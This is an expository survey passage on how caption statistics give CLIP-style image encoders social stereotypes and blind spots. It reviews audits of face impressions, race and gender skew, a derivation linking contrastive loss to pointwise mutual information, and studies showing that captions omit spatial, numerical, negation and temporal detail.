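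The human ratings came from the One Million Impressions dataset, in which at least 30 people rated each of 1,004 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes. To get a comparable trustworthiness rating from CLIP, the researchers measured a face's similarity to "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and subtracted its similarity to the same phrase with "untrustworthy". They calculated the rank correlation between CLIP's scores and the average human ratings, which is 1 if the faces fall in the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

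The models trained on LAION-2B agreed closely with people about who looked happy (0.88) or old (0.83), moderately about who looked attractive (0.48) or smart (0.42), and less about who looked trustworthy (0.36). They tended towards the opposite order from people on who looked alert (−0.29). The trustworthiness figure is an average across models that varied widely, the best of which reached 0.59. The average was only 0.04 for models trained on the smaller LAION-400M.

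A high correlation on trustworthiness means that CLIP's encoder has learned a human prejudice about faces. It does not mean that CLIP can spot honest people, since the faces did not belong to real people and neither the models nor the raters had any evidence of honesty.

Wolfe and colleagues also found that CLIP learned an impression more strongly when people shared it more widely. Across the three families of models, how closely CLIP matched human ratings of an attribute correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with how well the raters agreed about it. In a regression, rater agreement predicted this match far better than dataset size did, and model size had no significant effect.

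Widely shared views probably do appear more consistently in captions, but two other things could also explain why encoders match human ratings better when raters agree. Raters agree most about visible traits, such as a smile or grey hair, which an encoder can also detect. And when raters disagree, their average rating is noisier, which lowers any correlation with it. Race is an exception. Raters agreed well about which faces looked white, but the LAION-2B models' scores for "white" had an average correlation of 0.00 with their ratings, perhaps because captions rarely mention that someone is white.

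Hausladen and Knott (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested which features of a face change the scores CLIP gives it. They used synthetic faces in which age, gender, race, expression, lighting and pose varied independently. Age, gender and race all affected the scores, and faces of Black women received extreme scores across ages and expressions. But lighting had as large an effect as age, and expression had a larger one. If the women in an ordinary photo collection smile more than the men, a researcher could mistake the effect of smiling for an effect of gender.

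Researchers have since found human-like impressions in a complete system, ChatGPT. Its ratings of faces resembled those of an average person, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*. When ChatGPT rated the same faces twice, its two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people. The result does not show whether the impressions came from ChatGPT's image processing or its language training.

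### Newer encoders and other languages

Audits published since 2025 still find stereotypes, including in the SigLIP family. Ghate and colleagues found that effect sizes were about 0.39 higher in models trained on WebLI, SigLIP's dataset, than in models trained on CC12M, a smaller dataset that replaces people's names with a general word. Models trained on LAION were only slightly closer to CC12M, with effect sizes 0.33 higher. A larger encoder does not reliably reduce skew either. *Data Matters Most*, another 2025 audit, found that it reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP but increased gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP.

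In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested four multilingual encoders, including SigLIP 2, in ten languages, using FairFace and a second set of 4,934 faces. The prompts concerned crime, warmth (such as "a trustworthy person") or power ("a powerful person").

One study found that all four multilingual encoders it tested had more gender skew than their English-only counterparts. NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2, which process every language with one shared text encoder, carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. Turkish, for instance, has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". Encoders that kept languages more separate largely avoided carrying over these stereotypes. SigLIP 2 had less skew on warmth and power, but it kept the English associations with crime and strengthened them in languages with few captions, such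 as Xhosa.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The text of an earlier version of the audit, which covered three encoders, gives NLLB-CLIP's English score for gender and crime as 2.58, but its table by language lists 2.58 under race and crime. The table's score for gender and crime is 0.07 on FairFace, well below the 1.19 of the English CLIP model with the same image encoder. If the table is right, the conclusion that every multilingual encoder is worse than its English counterpart does not hold for this measure.

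Al Sahili and colleagues also use the name "max skew" for a different calculation from MaxSkew. They divide the difference between two groups' average similarities by one of the averages. Averages of 0.22 and 0.20 give a skew of 0.1, while 0.02 and 0.01 give a skew of 1, even though the second pair is closer together. In the table by language, NLLB-CLIP's score for race and crime in Finnish is 17.27. A score that high may come more from a denominator near zero than from a very strong stereotype.

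The differences between languages in this audit come from the text encoder, since a photo's vector is the same whether the prompt is in English or Turkish. A VLM built on SigLIP 2 normally processes Turkish with its language model instead. The results on English stereotypes in Turkish therefore apply to multilingual image search, but not directly to an agent that answers a Turkish user.

### What else moves the scores

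The choice of words and pictures affects individual results more than the overall pattern. Ghate and colleagues replaced the traditional lists of pleasant and unpleasant items with words and photos that people had rated. The proportion of tests with an effect of at least 0.2 rose only from 68% to 70%, and the average directions stayed the same. But the variance of the text-only tests fell by a third, so a good deal of the earlier spread had come from the particular words. So-B-IT's word list also depends on its creators' choices. They selected words they expected to be harmful, some of them suggested by GPT-3.5, and they acknowledge a Western focus.

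Hirota and colleagues examined four collections of real photos that researchers use to measure gender bias. In one of them, a simple classifier guessed a person's labelled gender correctly 81% of the time from only a list of the objects in the photo. If a search for "nurse" skews toward women, the encoder could therefore be responding to the objects around them rather than to the women themselves.

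The researchers then altered the photos without changing anyone's perceived gender, and recalculated MaxSkew for the top 1,000 results. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of CLIP ViT-B/32 by about 17% on average. For a SigLIP encoder the average change was about 5%, although SigLIP was more sensitive to the background. When the researchers slightly blurred the backgrounds, only one of SigLIP's top ten photos for "an unkind person" stayed in the top ten. Changes like these were enough to alter the models' ranking from least to most biased.

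Changing the lighting had little effect on these gender scores. This is compatible with Hausladen and Knott's finding, because lighting can change how CLIP scores every face without changing the balance between men and women, if both appear in similar light.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not reliably measure gender bias. This holds for how an encoder reacts to gender alone. But an agent sees whole photos, and if women's photos rank lower because of the rooms they stand in, the women are still worse off. So although the controlled faces isolate the cause, ordinary photos give a better idea of the result, at least for similar photos.

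Most of these audits rely on labels that describe how a person looks to someone else. People who labelled the FairFace photos judged race and gender from appearance. Hirota and colleagues also use perceived gender, with only two categories. The participants in Casual Conversations stated their own age and gender, but the skin-tone labels describe how they appear. Perceived labels are suitable for testing what the encoder responds to, since it receives only pixels. They are worse for finding out who is harmed, because they can misclassify people and leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

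None of these scores measures harmful acts. An effect of 1.05 means that Middle Eastern faces are, on average, about one standard deviation closer to "terrorist" than other faces are, but the encoder might still choose "man with a beard" over "terrorist" for every one of them. A search for terrorists among ordinary portraits always returns 100 people, even though it has no correct answer. The labelling experiment is closer to a harmful act because a photo app could show a user the label "cockroach", though a developer could prevent that by removing the label. Whether these associations cause harm depends largely on the software around the encoder. A photo library that sorts by date never uses them, but a program that shortlists the ten most "trustworthy" applicants from a thousand portraits would select from the top of the ranking, where small average differences have their largest effect.

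## How caption statistics become associations in the encoder

An encoder trained with a contrastive loss lowers that loss by learning which words tend to accompany which images. It therefore learns to connect concepts such as women, nurses and crime, even though the loss has no terms for them. An ideal encoder's score for each combination of image and text can be calculated exactly.

### The ideal score

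A batch of $N$ captions contains one that came with photo $x$ and $N-1$ drawn at random from the dataset. The overall frequency of caption $y$ is $p(y)$, and its frequency with photo $x$ is $p(y\mid x)$.

1. If caption $j$ is the match, the probability of finding exactly these captions in the batch is $p(y_j\mid x)$ multiplied by $p(y_k)$ for every other caption $k$.
2. Dividing by the product of all $N$ values of $p(y_k)$, which is the same whichever caption is the match, leaves $p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)$. The probability that caption $j$ is the match is proportional to this ratio.
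3. The loss is lowest when the share that the encoder gives each caption equals that probability. The share is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ the temperature, so $e^{s/\tau}$ has to be proportional to the ratio too.
4. The other half of the loss concerns picking the right photo for a caption. The same steps give the ratio $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$.

Both ratios equal $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$, where $p(x,y)$ is how often the photo and the caption occur together. Picking captions for a photo would tolerate an extra factor that varies from photo to photo, and picking photos for a caption would tolerate one that varies from caption to caption. Only a single constant $C$ is compatible with both:

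$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+C$$

The fraction compares how often the photo and caption occur together with how often they would if captions were assigned at random. Its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki et al., 2024) restates the result from earlier work. SigLIP's loss has the same ideal with a different constant, because the odds that a photo and caption match are this fraction multiplied by the odds of a match in the whole batch.

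Suppose each image in a dataset shows either one woman or one man, and nothing else in it matters. Women appear in half of all images but in 90% of those captioned "nurse". Women and "nurse" occur together 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59. For men the ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and its logarithm is −1.61. The constant cancels out, so the ideal scores for pairing "nurse" with a woman and with a man differ by ln 9, about 2.2.

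At a temperature of 0.01, this is a difference of only 0.022 in cosine similarity, but a gap that small can count as a large effect on the embedding association test.

The ideal score depends on how much a group's share of images with a given caption differs from its share of all images, not on raw numbers. If women made up 30% of all images and 30% of those captioned "engineer", the ideal scores for women and men would be equal, even though most pictured engineers would be men.

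### Why a trained encoder only approximates it

Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why a trained encoder falls short of the ideal. Training may not find the best solution, and a product of two vectors of limited length cannot reproduce every pattern of co-occurrence. The cosine also cannot go below −1, but the ideal score for a photo and a caption that never occur together is minus infinity.

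The encoder is also limited by its training data. Most photos appear with only one caption, so there is no way to count how often a particular photo goes with "nurse". The encoder has to generalise from photos that look similar, and it may rely on the wrong similarity.

If captioners are as likely to write "nurse" for a man in scrubs as for a woman in scrubs, for example, the ideal scores between "nurse" and the two photos are equal, even though most pictured nurses are women. An encoder that has not fully separated scrubs from gender would still score the woman's photo higher. If captioners tend to write "doctor" for the man instead, even an ideal encoder would reproduce that difference.

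A plain portrait has no job clues such as scrubs, so the face is the main evidence. The ideal score for a word like "nurse" then depends mostly on how often captions use it for people who look like that. This is one reason why tests on cropped faces reveal stereotypes that might matter less in a photo of a hospital ward.

### Counting people in LAION-400M

Comparing a real encoder with these statistics requires counting who appears with which words. Girrbach and colleagues did this for LAION-400M. They used a detection program to draw boxes around 276.8 million apparent people. They then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

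Three VLMs each labelled the gender in a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers trained a SigLIP model on 100,000 selected boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used it to label the whole dataset. They built a second classifier for race and ethnicity in much the same way, starting from images whose captions contained related words.

One annotator checked the boxes in 200 images and found them correct in 82.5%. In 10% a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5% a person had no box. Two annotators then labelled gender and race in 648 images. The gender classifier never confused men with women in this sample, though it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. For race, the classifier's agreement with the annotators was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected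 by chance. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654.

The labelling models had also learned from web data, which could make the counts more stereotyped than the images. Given the human check, this is a small concern for gender and a larger one for race.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Girrbach and colleagues say this explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender. The imbalance alone doesn't support that explanation, because the ideal score corrects for how often men appear overall. A male default would follow if men appeared more often with words such as "person" than they do overall. This could happen if captions mention gender more often when the subject is a woman.

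The researchers then collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

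An increase of 206% means 3.06 times the expected share. By the formula above, if nothing else in the image mattered, the ideal score for pairing an image with a crime caption would be 1.4 higher when the image shows a Middle Eastern person than when it shows a white person. The strong link between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" in OpenCLIP is consistent with this, although that model was trained on the larger LAION-2B. The person in an image with a crime word in its caption might be a police officer, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal, but the encoder would learn the association anyway.

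A sentiment program also rated 33% of captions for images of men as negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people.

### What the linear fit shows

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such counts predict an encoder's gender bias. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the captions that contained the word and came with an image showing only women or only men. The dataset's bias for that word was the share of these captions whose images showed only women. The encoder's bias was the word's average similarity to pictures of women minus its average similarity to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation.

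For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a straight line through these points accounted for a fraction of 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 of the variation between words ($R^2$), depending on the test pictures. The highest value came from pictures taken from LAION itself. Results were similar across 12 CLIP models. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, $R^2$ was 0.63 and 0.64, based on how many of 100 generated pictures per word showed a woman. The summary that counts predict 60–70% of gender bias comes from these figures.

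$R^2$ describes differences between words, so it does not show that captions cause 60–70% of the bias. If an encoder moved every word equally closer to men than the counts warrant, the fitted line would shift but $R^2$ would not change.

The fit also cannot isolate the effect of this dataset. Other collections of web images probably link women with nursing too, so an encoder trained on one of them might fit LAION's counts nearly as well. The LAION-400M counts also predicted bias in Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B instead. Still, the fit makes it very likely that the encoder's associations are related to what people write about women and men. The encoder's bias cannot have produced the counts, although OpenAI's older CLIP model had already influenced which image-caption pairs LAION kept.

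The ideal score predicts a curve rather than a straight line. Raising the share of women from 50% to 60% increases the ideal difference by 0.41, while raising it from 85% to 95% increases it by 1.21. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points, so most of the unexplained variation has some other source. That source may be indirect association, in which a word that rarely appears with people acquires a gender from words that often appear beside it.

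Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain CLIP on data with altered counts, which would be stronger evidence that the counts cause the associations than a better-fitting curve. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images of people who were not white had captions containing the test words.

### Datasets compared with model size

If associations come from the training data, they should differ more between encoders trained on different data than between encoders of different sizes. Ghate and colleagues found this in their 131 CLIP models. In a single regression on dataset, dataset size, architecture and number of parameters, only the choice of dataset had a significant effect.

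DFN, a family of datasets in which a neural network selects the image-text pairs, had the largest effect. Models trained on it had effect sizes 0.61 higher than those trained on CC12M, the dataset without people's names. The increase over CC12M was 0.35 for OpenAI's data and 0.31 for MetaCLIP. The DFN result fits the idea that filtering for accuracy increases bias, but the increase was smaller for DataComp (0.36) than for CommonPool (0.40), the unfiltered source of DataComp.

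Ghate and colleagues also report that bias often correlates with performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. This holds mainly for the harmless control tests. The more accurate a model was, the more strongly it associated pleasant things with flowers rather than insects (a correlation of 0.56) and with musical instruments rather than weapons (0.78). For race, the correlation was significant only when the tests used images alone (0.35), and for age it was mostly insignificant. For gender, it was negative in two settings (−0.51 and −0.27), so more accurate models shifted pleasant associations towards men. A better encoder seems to learn common associations more accurately, but it is not more prejudiced on every measure.

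Al Sahili and colleagues separated the effects of model size and training data more directly in *Data Matters Most*. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, using two model sizes for each and versions of OpenCLIP trained on 400 million or 2 billion LAION image-text pairs. They tested the encoders on FairFace portraits and on PATA, a set of photos of people in various settings. The scores below measure how unevenly each encoder assigned crime labels across groups. A score of 0.5 means one group received these labels 50% more often than another, and the race scores are averages over all pairs of groups.

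| Encoder | Training pairs | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP, large | 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
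| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger OpenCLIP models had higher race scores in all four comparisons and higher gender scores in three. The larger CLIP model had much lower gender scores.

Some of the study's conclusions do not match its table. Al Sahili and colleagues write that CLIP's racial skew stayed flat as the model grew, but its race score for crime nearly tripled on FairFace and fell by more than half on PATA. They write that more LAION data made every measure worse, but two of the eight crime comparisons improved. They also say in the abstract that LAION led to better gender fairness than OpenAI's data, although the large OpenCLIP model had far higher gender scores than the large CLIP model. The encoders gave crime labels to only 3–13% of the portraits, and ratios between such small percentages are unstable. The table is good evidence that enlarging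 an encoder does not reliably make it fairer, but poor evidence about which dataset is fairer.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested whether 194 models of up to 3.6 billion parameters rely on features that usually accompany the right answer, rather than testing for stereotypes as such. One task was to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, where blond men are rare. The other was to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, might point to the wrong answer. They scored each encoder by worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group of pictures it handles worst.

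The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with the hair score and 0.05 with the car score. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the car score, where it scored higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13.

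They attribute a 25-point gap on the car task to curation alone. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% and those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%, but the two groups also differed in architecture. Models trained on DFN-2B, another curated dataset of similar size, averaged 62.8%, about the same as models trained on the more loosely filtered LAION-2B (62.2%).

DFN data has the best average on the hair task in this study but does worst in Ghate and colleagues' comparison. The two results are compatible because a photo shows the correct answer for hair colour but not for the pleasantness of a group of people. Data that makes an encoder better at using visible evidence can also make it better at learning what captions associate with a face. A developer who chooses an encoder for its accuracy on unusual combinations therefore cannot assume that it has weaker stereotypes.

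### Encoders trained without captions

Captions may not be the only source of these associations. Photos show men in offices more often than women, and an encoder could learn that from pixels. Encoders trained on images alone serve as a control.

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) tested two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photos without the labels. iGPT had learned to predict the next pixel of an image, and SimCLRv2 to recognise altered copies of the same photo. In embedding association tests made entirely of pictures, both models placed men closer to career pictures and women closer to family pictures, with effect sizes of 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2. The family pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, so the association with women was not simply due to more women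 appearing in them.

Both encoders also linked Black people with weapons and white people with tools. But 7 of the 15 tests found no significant human-like bias in either encoder, and several used fewer than ten pictures per group.

A positive result in such a test does not always reflect something the encoder learned. In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran the tests on an untrained network with random weights, and it too appeared to have many biases. For 13 of these, they shuffled the pixels in the pictures of the groups or objects being compared, leaving only the overall mix of colours and brightness, and 11 of the biases remained. Pictures chosen as pleasant tend to be bright, so they can end up closer to pictures of people with light skin. This casts doubt on iGPT's large effect for skin tone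 (1.26). Brightness is a less obvious explanation for the link between women and family.

The training task also matters. Sirotkin and colleagues compared 11 caption-free models with the same architecture and the same ImageNet photos. Models trained contrastively, by matching altered copies of the same photo, had 8 to 12 biases significant at the 0.01 level. A model trained to predict a photo's rotation had none. Contrastive training may therefore strengthen associations even without text.

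Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, found that two encoders trained on the same images can have opposite biases. DINO placed European Americans closer to pleasant pictures than it placed Native Americans (0.84), while MAE did the reverse (−1.15). However, all six models compared linked family more with women than with men, and unpleasant pictures more with Arab Muslims than with other people. Associations shared by models with such different training tasks probably come from the training photos or from the test pictures.

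Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether changing the training photos changes an encoder's bias, a kind of experiment that is missing for captions. They used an image generator to change the gender of people in ImageNet photos, added 159,393 edited photos to the training data and trained two encoders from scratch. The link between gender and career fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in one encoder but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in the other. Changing the photos can thus change the bias, though not reliably in the intended direction.

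LAION's images also contain associations of their own. Girrbach and colleagues had a VLM describe each person from the image, without the original alt-text, then calculated which topics occurred with each group more often than expected by chance. Weapons and the military were among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers were among those for white women. The VLM may have added some stereotypes itself.

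Language training can nevertheless add associations to a caption-free encoder. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) studied SteerViT, which adds trainable layers to a frozen encoder so that a text prompt can direct it to part of an image. The main version uses DINOv2, which was trained without captions. The researchers showed SteerViT grids of four faces and recorded which face it highlighted most.

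With the added layers switched off, the encoder highlighted a woman in 54.5% of grids with two women and two men. With them on, it highlighted a woman only 15.4% of the time when given the prompt "the person". In grids of four women of different races, it highlighted the Black woman 75.6% of the time when given "the man", compared with 25% by chance. It highlighted Black people 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words, even though "criminal" and "thief" never appeared in the captions used to train the layers.

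This experiment shows that text-based training can produce a stereotype that the encoder's own pattern of highlights lacks. It cannot show that DINOv2 had no association between race and crime, because the prompt has no effect without the added layers. The captions also named image regions for a pointing task, and were not web alt-text.

SteerViT exists in versions built on other encoders, which allows a rough comparison of encoders trained with and without web captions. Given "the man", SteerViT selected the Black woman in 55% of grids with SigLIP and 47% with SigLIP 2, compared with 63% with MAE and 76% with DINOv2, the two encoders trained without captions. For crime words, both SigLIP versions fell between MAE and DINOv2. If web captions were the main source of these errors, the SigLIP versions should have been the worst. The comparison is weak evidence because it includes only a few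 versions of each kind and the encoders also learned from different images. A cleaner test would train two encoders on the same photos of people, one with the captions and one without.

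## What captions leave out and the encoder learns to ignore

Captions also shape an encoder through what they leave out. People omit some kinds of information so regularly that even billions of captions contain little of it.

### Why people omit the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow four unspoken maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Quality means saying only what one has evidence for. Relevance means keeping to the subject, and Manner means being clear and brief. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used these maxims to predict which details caption writers leave out.

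Suppose someone posts a family photo with the caption "Sunday tea at Grandma's". An inventory of the photo might include the following:

| In the photo | Why the caption omits it |
|---|---|
| Three mugs and a red kettle | Nobody needs the number of mugs (Quantity) |
| The kettle is to the left of the mugs | "Left" depends on whose viewpoint one takes (Manner) |
| There is no milk | Countless other things are absent too (Quantity) |
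| Someone is about to pour | It is obvious, and the writer may not recall what came next (Quantity, Quality) |
| Grandma is white | The family takes it for granted (Quantity) |
| A boy at the edge of the picture is close to tears | The post is about tea (Relevance) |

The omissions are reasonable, and few readers would miss the details, but a household robot would need several of them to pour the tea.

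Sellers have another reason to omit details. A cooperative speaker would mention a scratch that matters to the buyer, but a seller may prefer not to.

Even people hired to describe photos leave out most of the contents. Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, looked at 500 photos in which other workers had labelled every object. On average, a photo contained 8.04 main objects and a caption named 2.7 of them. One caption can therefore fit very different photos. *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a caption about a dog running with a tennis ball, which fits a dog on snow as well as a dog on grass.

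### Space, number, negation and time

Kamath and colleagues tested their predictions on LAION-2B. For each type of information, they searched the captions for a short list of words, such as "left of" or "before". Many matches mean something else, as in "jeans under $25", so they checked 100 matches of each type by hand and estimated how many captions really describe something visible in the image.

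They then tested models on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Space:** 412 photos of two household objects, with a choice between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of".
- **Number:** 507 pictures of two to ten things to count.
- **Negation:** 800 pictures of an object, with four captions that each say the object is not something. Only one is true.
- **Time:** 200 questions on whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event.

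The table gives the estimated shares of captions and the percentage of correct answers. The OpenCLIP row covers five sizes of encoder trained on LAION. LLaVA-1.5, Molmo and Qwen2-VL are open VLMs from 2023 and 2024.

| | Space | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a search word | 0.3% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Captions that really express it | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
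| Guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP | 26–31 | 43–64 | 12–13 | 52–59 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION-2B captions. The figure for spatial phrases is probably somewhat low, because the search covered only four of them and left out "behind" and "next to".

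On average, the open models (six OpenCLIP encoders and four VLMs, two versions each of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo) trail people by 54 points. The encoders trail by about 64 points and the VLMs by about 40. The VLMs' training data also included more of the language that web captions tend to leave out. For example, counts appear in an estimated 16.8% of Molmo's training texts, ten times the share in LAION-2B.

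OpenCLIP does worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". It picks the caption that names an attribute the object has, which is always wrong in this test. The word "not" appears only in the caption, so this failure comes from how the model processes captions and reveals little about the image encoder. The spatial and counting scores depend on both the text and image encoders.

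A bigger encoder or more data of the same kind does not close the gap. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs. As models and datasets grew, errors on ImageNet fell steeply, but errors on space and time did not. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate, matching people would require several orders of magnitude more computation.

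Captions from other languages did not help either. An encoder trained with translated captions scored 27.4 on space, 23.3 on counting and 51.5 on time, all below the English-trained encoder of the same size. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of every language omit these details. The counting result is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the test pictures came from LAION, which gave encoders trained on LAION an advantage.

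In a further experiment, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions to test whether people cannot describe such details or simply don't bother. With the original instructions of COCO, a widely used captioning dataset, 8 captions expressed a spatial relation, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 a relation in time. With instructions that asked for all four, the numbers rose to 14, 39, 52 and 44. Asking only for counts and positions had little effect on how often captions mentioned relations in time. Requiring at least 50 words roughly doubled the share of captions with counts and spatial relations but produced no negations or relations in time. People can evidently supply this information when asked, which supports the explanation from Grice's maxims.

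Better instructions would help only if models learned from the resulting captions. Kamath and colleagues did not collect enough new captions to test this, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on existing counting questions, mixed in to match the rate of counting their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4, compared with 50.7 after the same amount of ordinary training data.

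### What the loss rewards

Models score low in these tests on information that captions rarely include, but telling left from right may also be hard for other reasons. The training loss gives a reason to expect that rarity matters. If people write the same captions for a kettle with a frayed cord as for one with an intact cord, the encoder does not lower its loss by telling the two photos apart.

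A detail that captions mention occasionally is worth a little. Suppose half of all kettles are red and half are blue, and a fraction $m$ of captions name the colour. In a large batch, encoding the colour can lower the loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx m\,\log 2$$

The saving is 0.69 if every caption names the colour, 0.07 if one in ten does and 0.0007 if one in a thousand does. In practice it can be even smaller. Kamath and colleagues observe that captions usually mention a count or a position only after the most obvious content. If a caption reads "two kettles on a camping stove" and no other photo in the batch shows a camping stove, the encoder can find the right photo without counting the kettles.

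Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, tested this mechanism by changing captions while keeping the images the same. They made pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. Every caption named the digit, which served as the object, and the researchers varied how many of the other attributes it named. They measured the resulting bias as

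$$\text{MOAD}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{o}\big(\text{sim}_o^{+}-\text{sim}_o^{-}\big)-\operatorname{mean}_{a}\big(\text{sim}_a^{+}-\text{sim}_a^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\text{sim}_o^{+}$ is the average similarity of images that share object $o$, and $\text{sim}_o^{-}$ is the average similarity of images with different objects. The terms with $a$ do the same for attributes. If pictures of the same digit have an average similarity of 0.8 and pictures of different digits 0.2, the object difference is 0.6. If the averages for colour are 0.6 and 0.5, the attribute difference is 0.1 and MOAD is 0.25. A positive value means that objects affect the encoder's output more than attributes do.

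Bias towards the digit grew as the captions named fewer attributes. Schrodi and colleagues then trained five models, choosing a different property for each and naming it in every caption. Each model became biased towards its property, whether colour, thickness or something else. Only the captions changed, which is strong evidence that they caused the bias.

This effect depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that is visible. Captions usually name a kettle in a photo, for example, but often omit its colour. A word's overall frequency is a poor guide to the effect. Attribute words appear more often than object words in LAION-2B, yet most of the 98 encoders that Schrodi and colleagues measured favour objects.

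The researchers also trained three CLIP models on real captions from CC12M: one on full captions, one with half of each caption removed, and one with three quarters removed. Shorter captions made the models worse at finding the right caption for an image and left image and text vectors further apart. The clearest evidence on object bias, however, comes from the work with digits.

Across the 98 encoders, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and how well an encoder recognises attributes. Encoders that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at recognising attributes, so a developer can improve attribute recognition without reducing the bias.

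Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, went further and proved that an encoder can entirely lose properties that captions omit. Their proof assumes perfect training on a simplified version of the loss, and an encoder whose output has only as many dimensions as there are properties that captions reliably mention. The output then depends only on those properties. Real encoders are imperfectly trained and their outputs have hundreds of dimensions, so they may retain a detail that captions don't mention.

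Cai and colleagues also trained encoders on photos of objects in which colour, shape, size, background and camera height varied independently. When the captions named only colour, a classifier using the encoder's output could recover colour but hardly anything else. In computer-generated scenes where the properties depended on one another, the classifier could partly recover some properties that the captions omitted. An encoder might likewise retain information about a frayed cord if captions call old kettles "vintage" and old kettles tend to have frayed cords.

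In these experiments, the omitted properties never appeared in any caption. Web captions do mention positions occasionally, and 0.1% of LAION-2B is still about two million captions. An encoder trained on that dataset probably still represents positions, but weakly.

### People whose group goes unnamed

Captions omit some facts about people more often than others. Linguists call a word marked when it adds something to the default form, as "lioness" does to "lion". Similarly, people may write "a woman engineer" but rarely "a man engineer". *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of language models, cites earlier evidence that web text tends to leave whiteness and masculinity unmarked.

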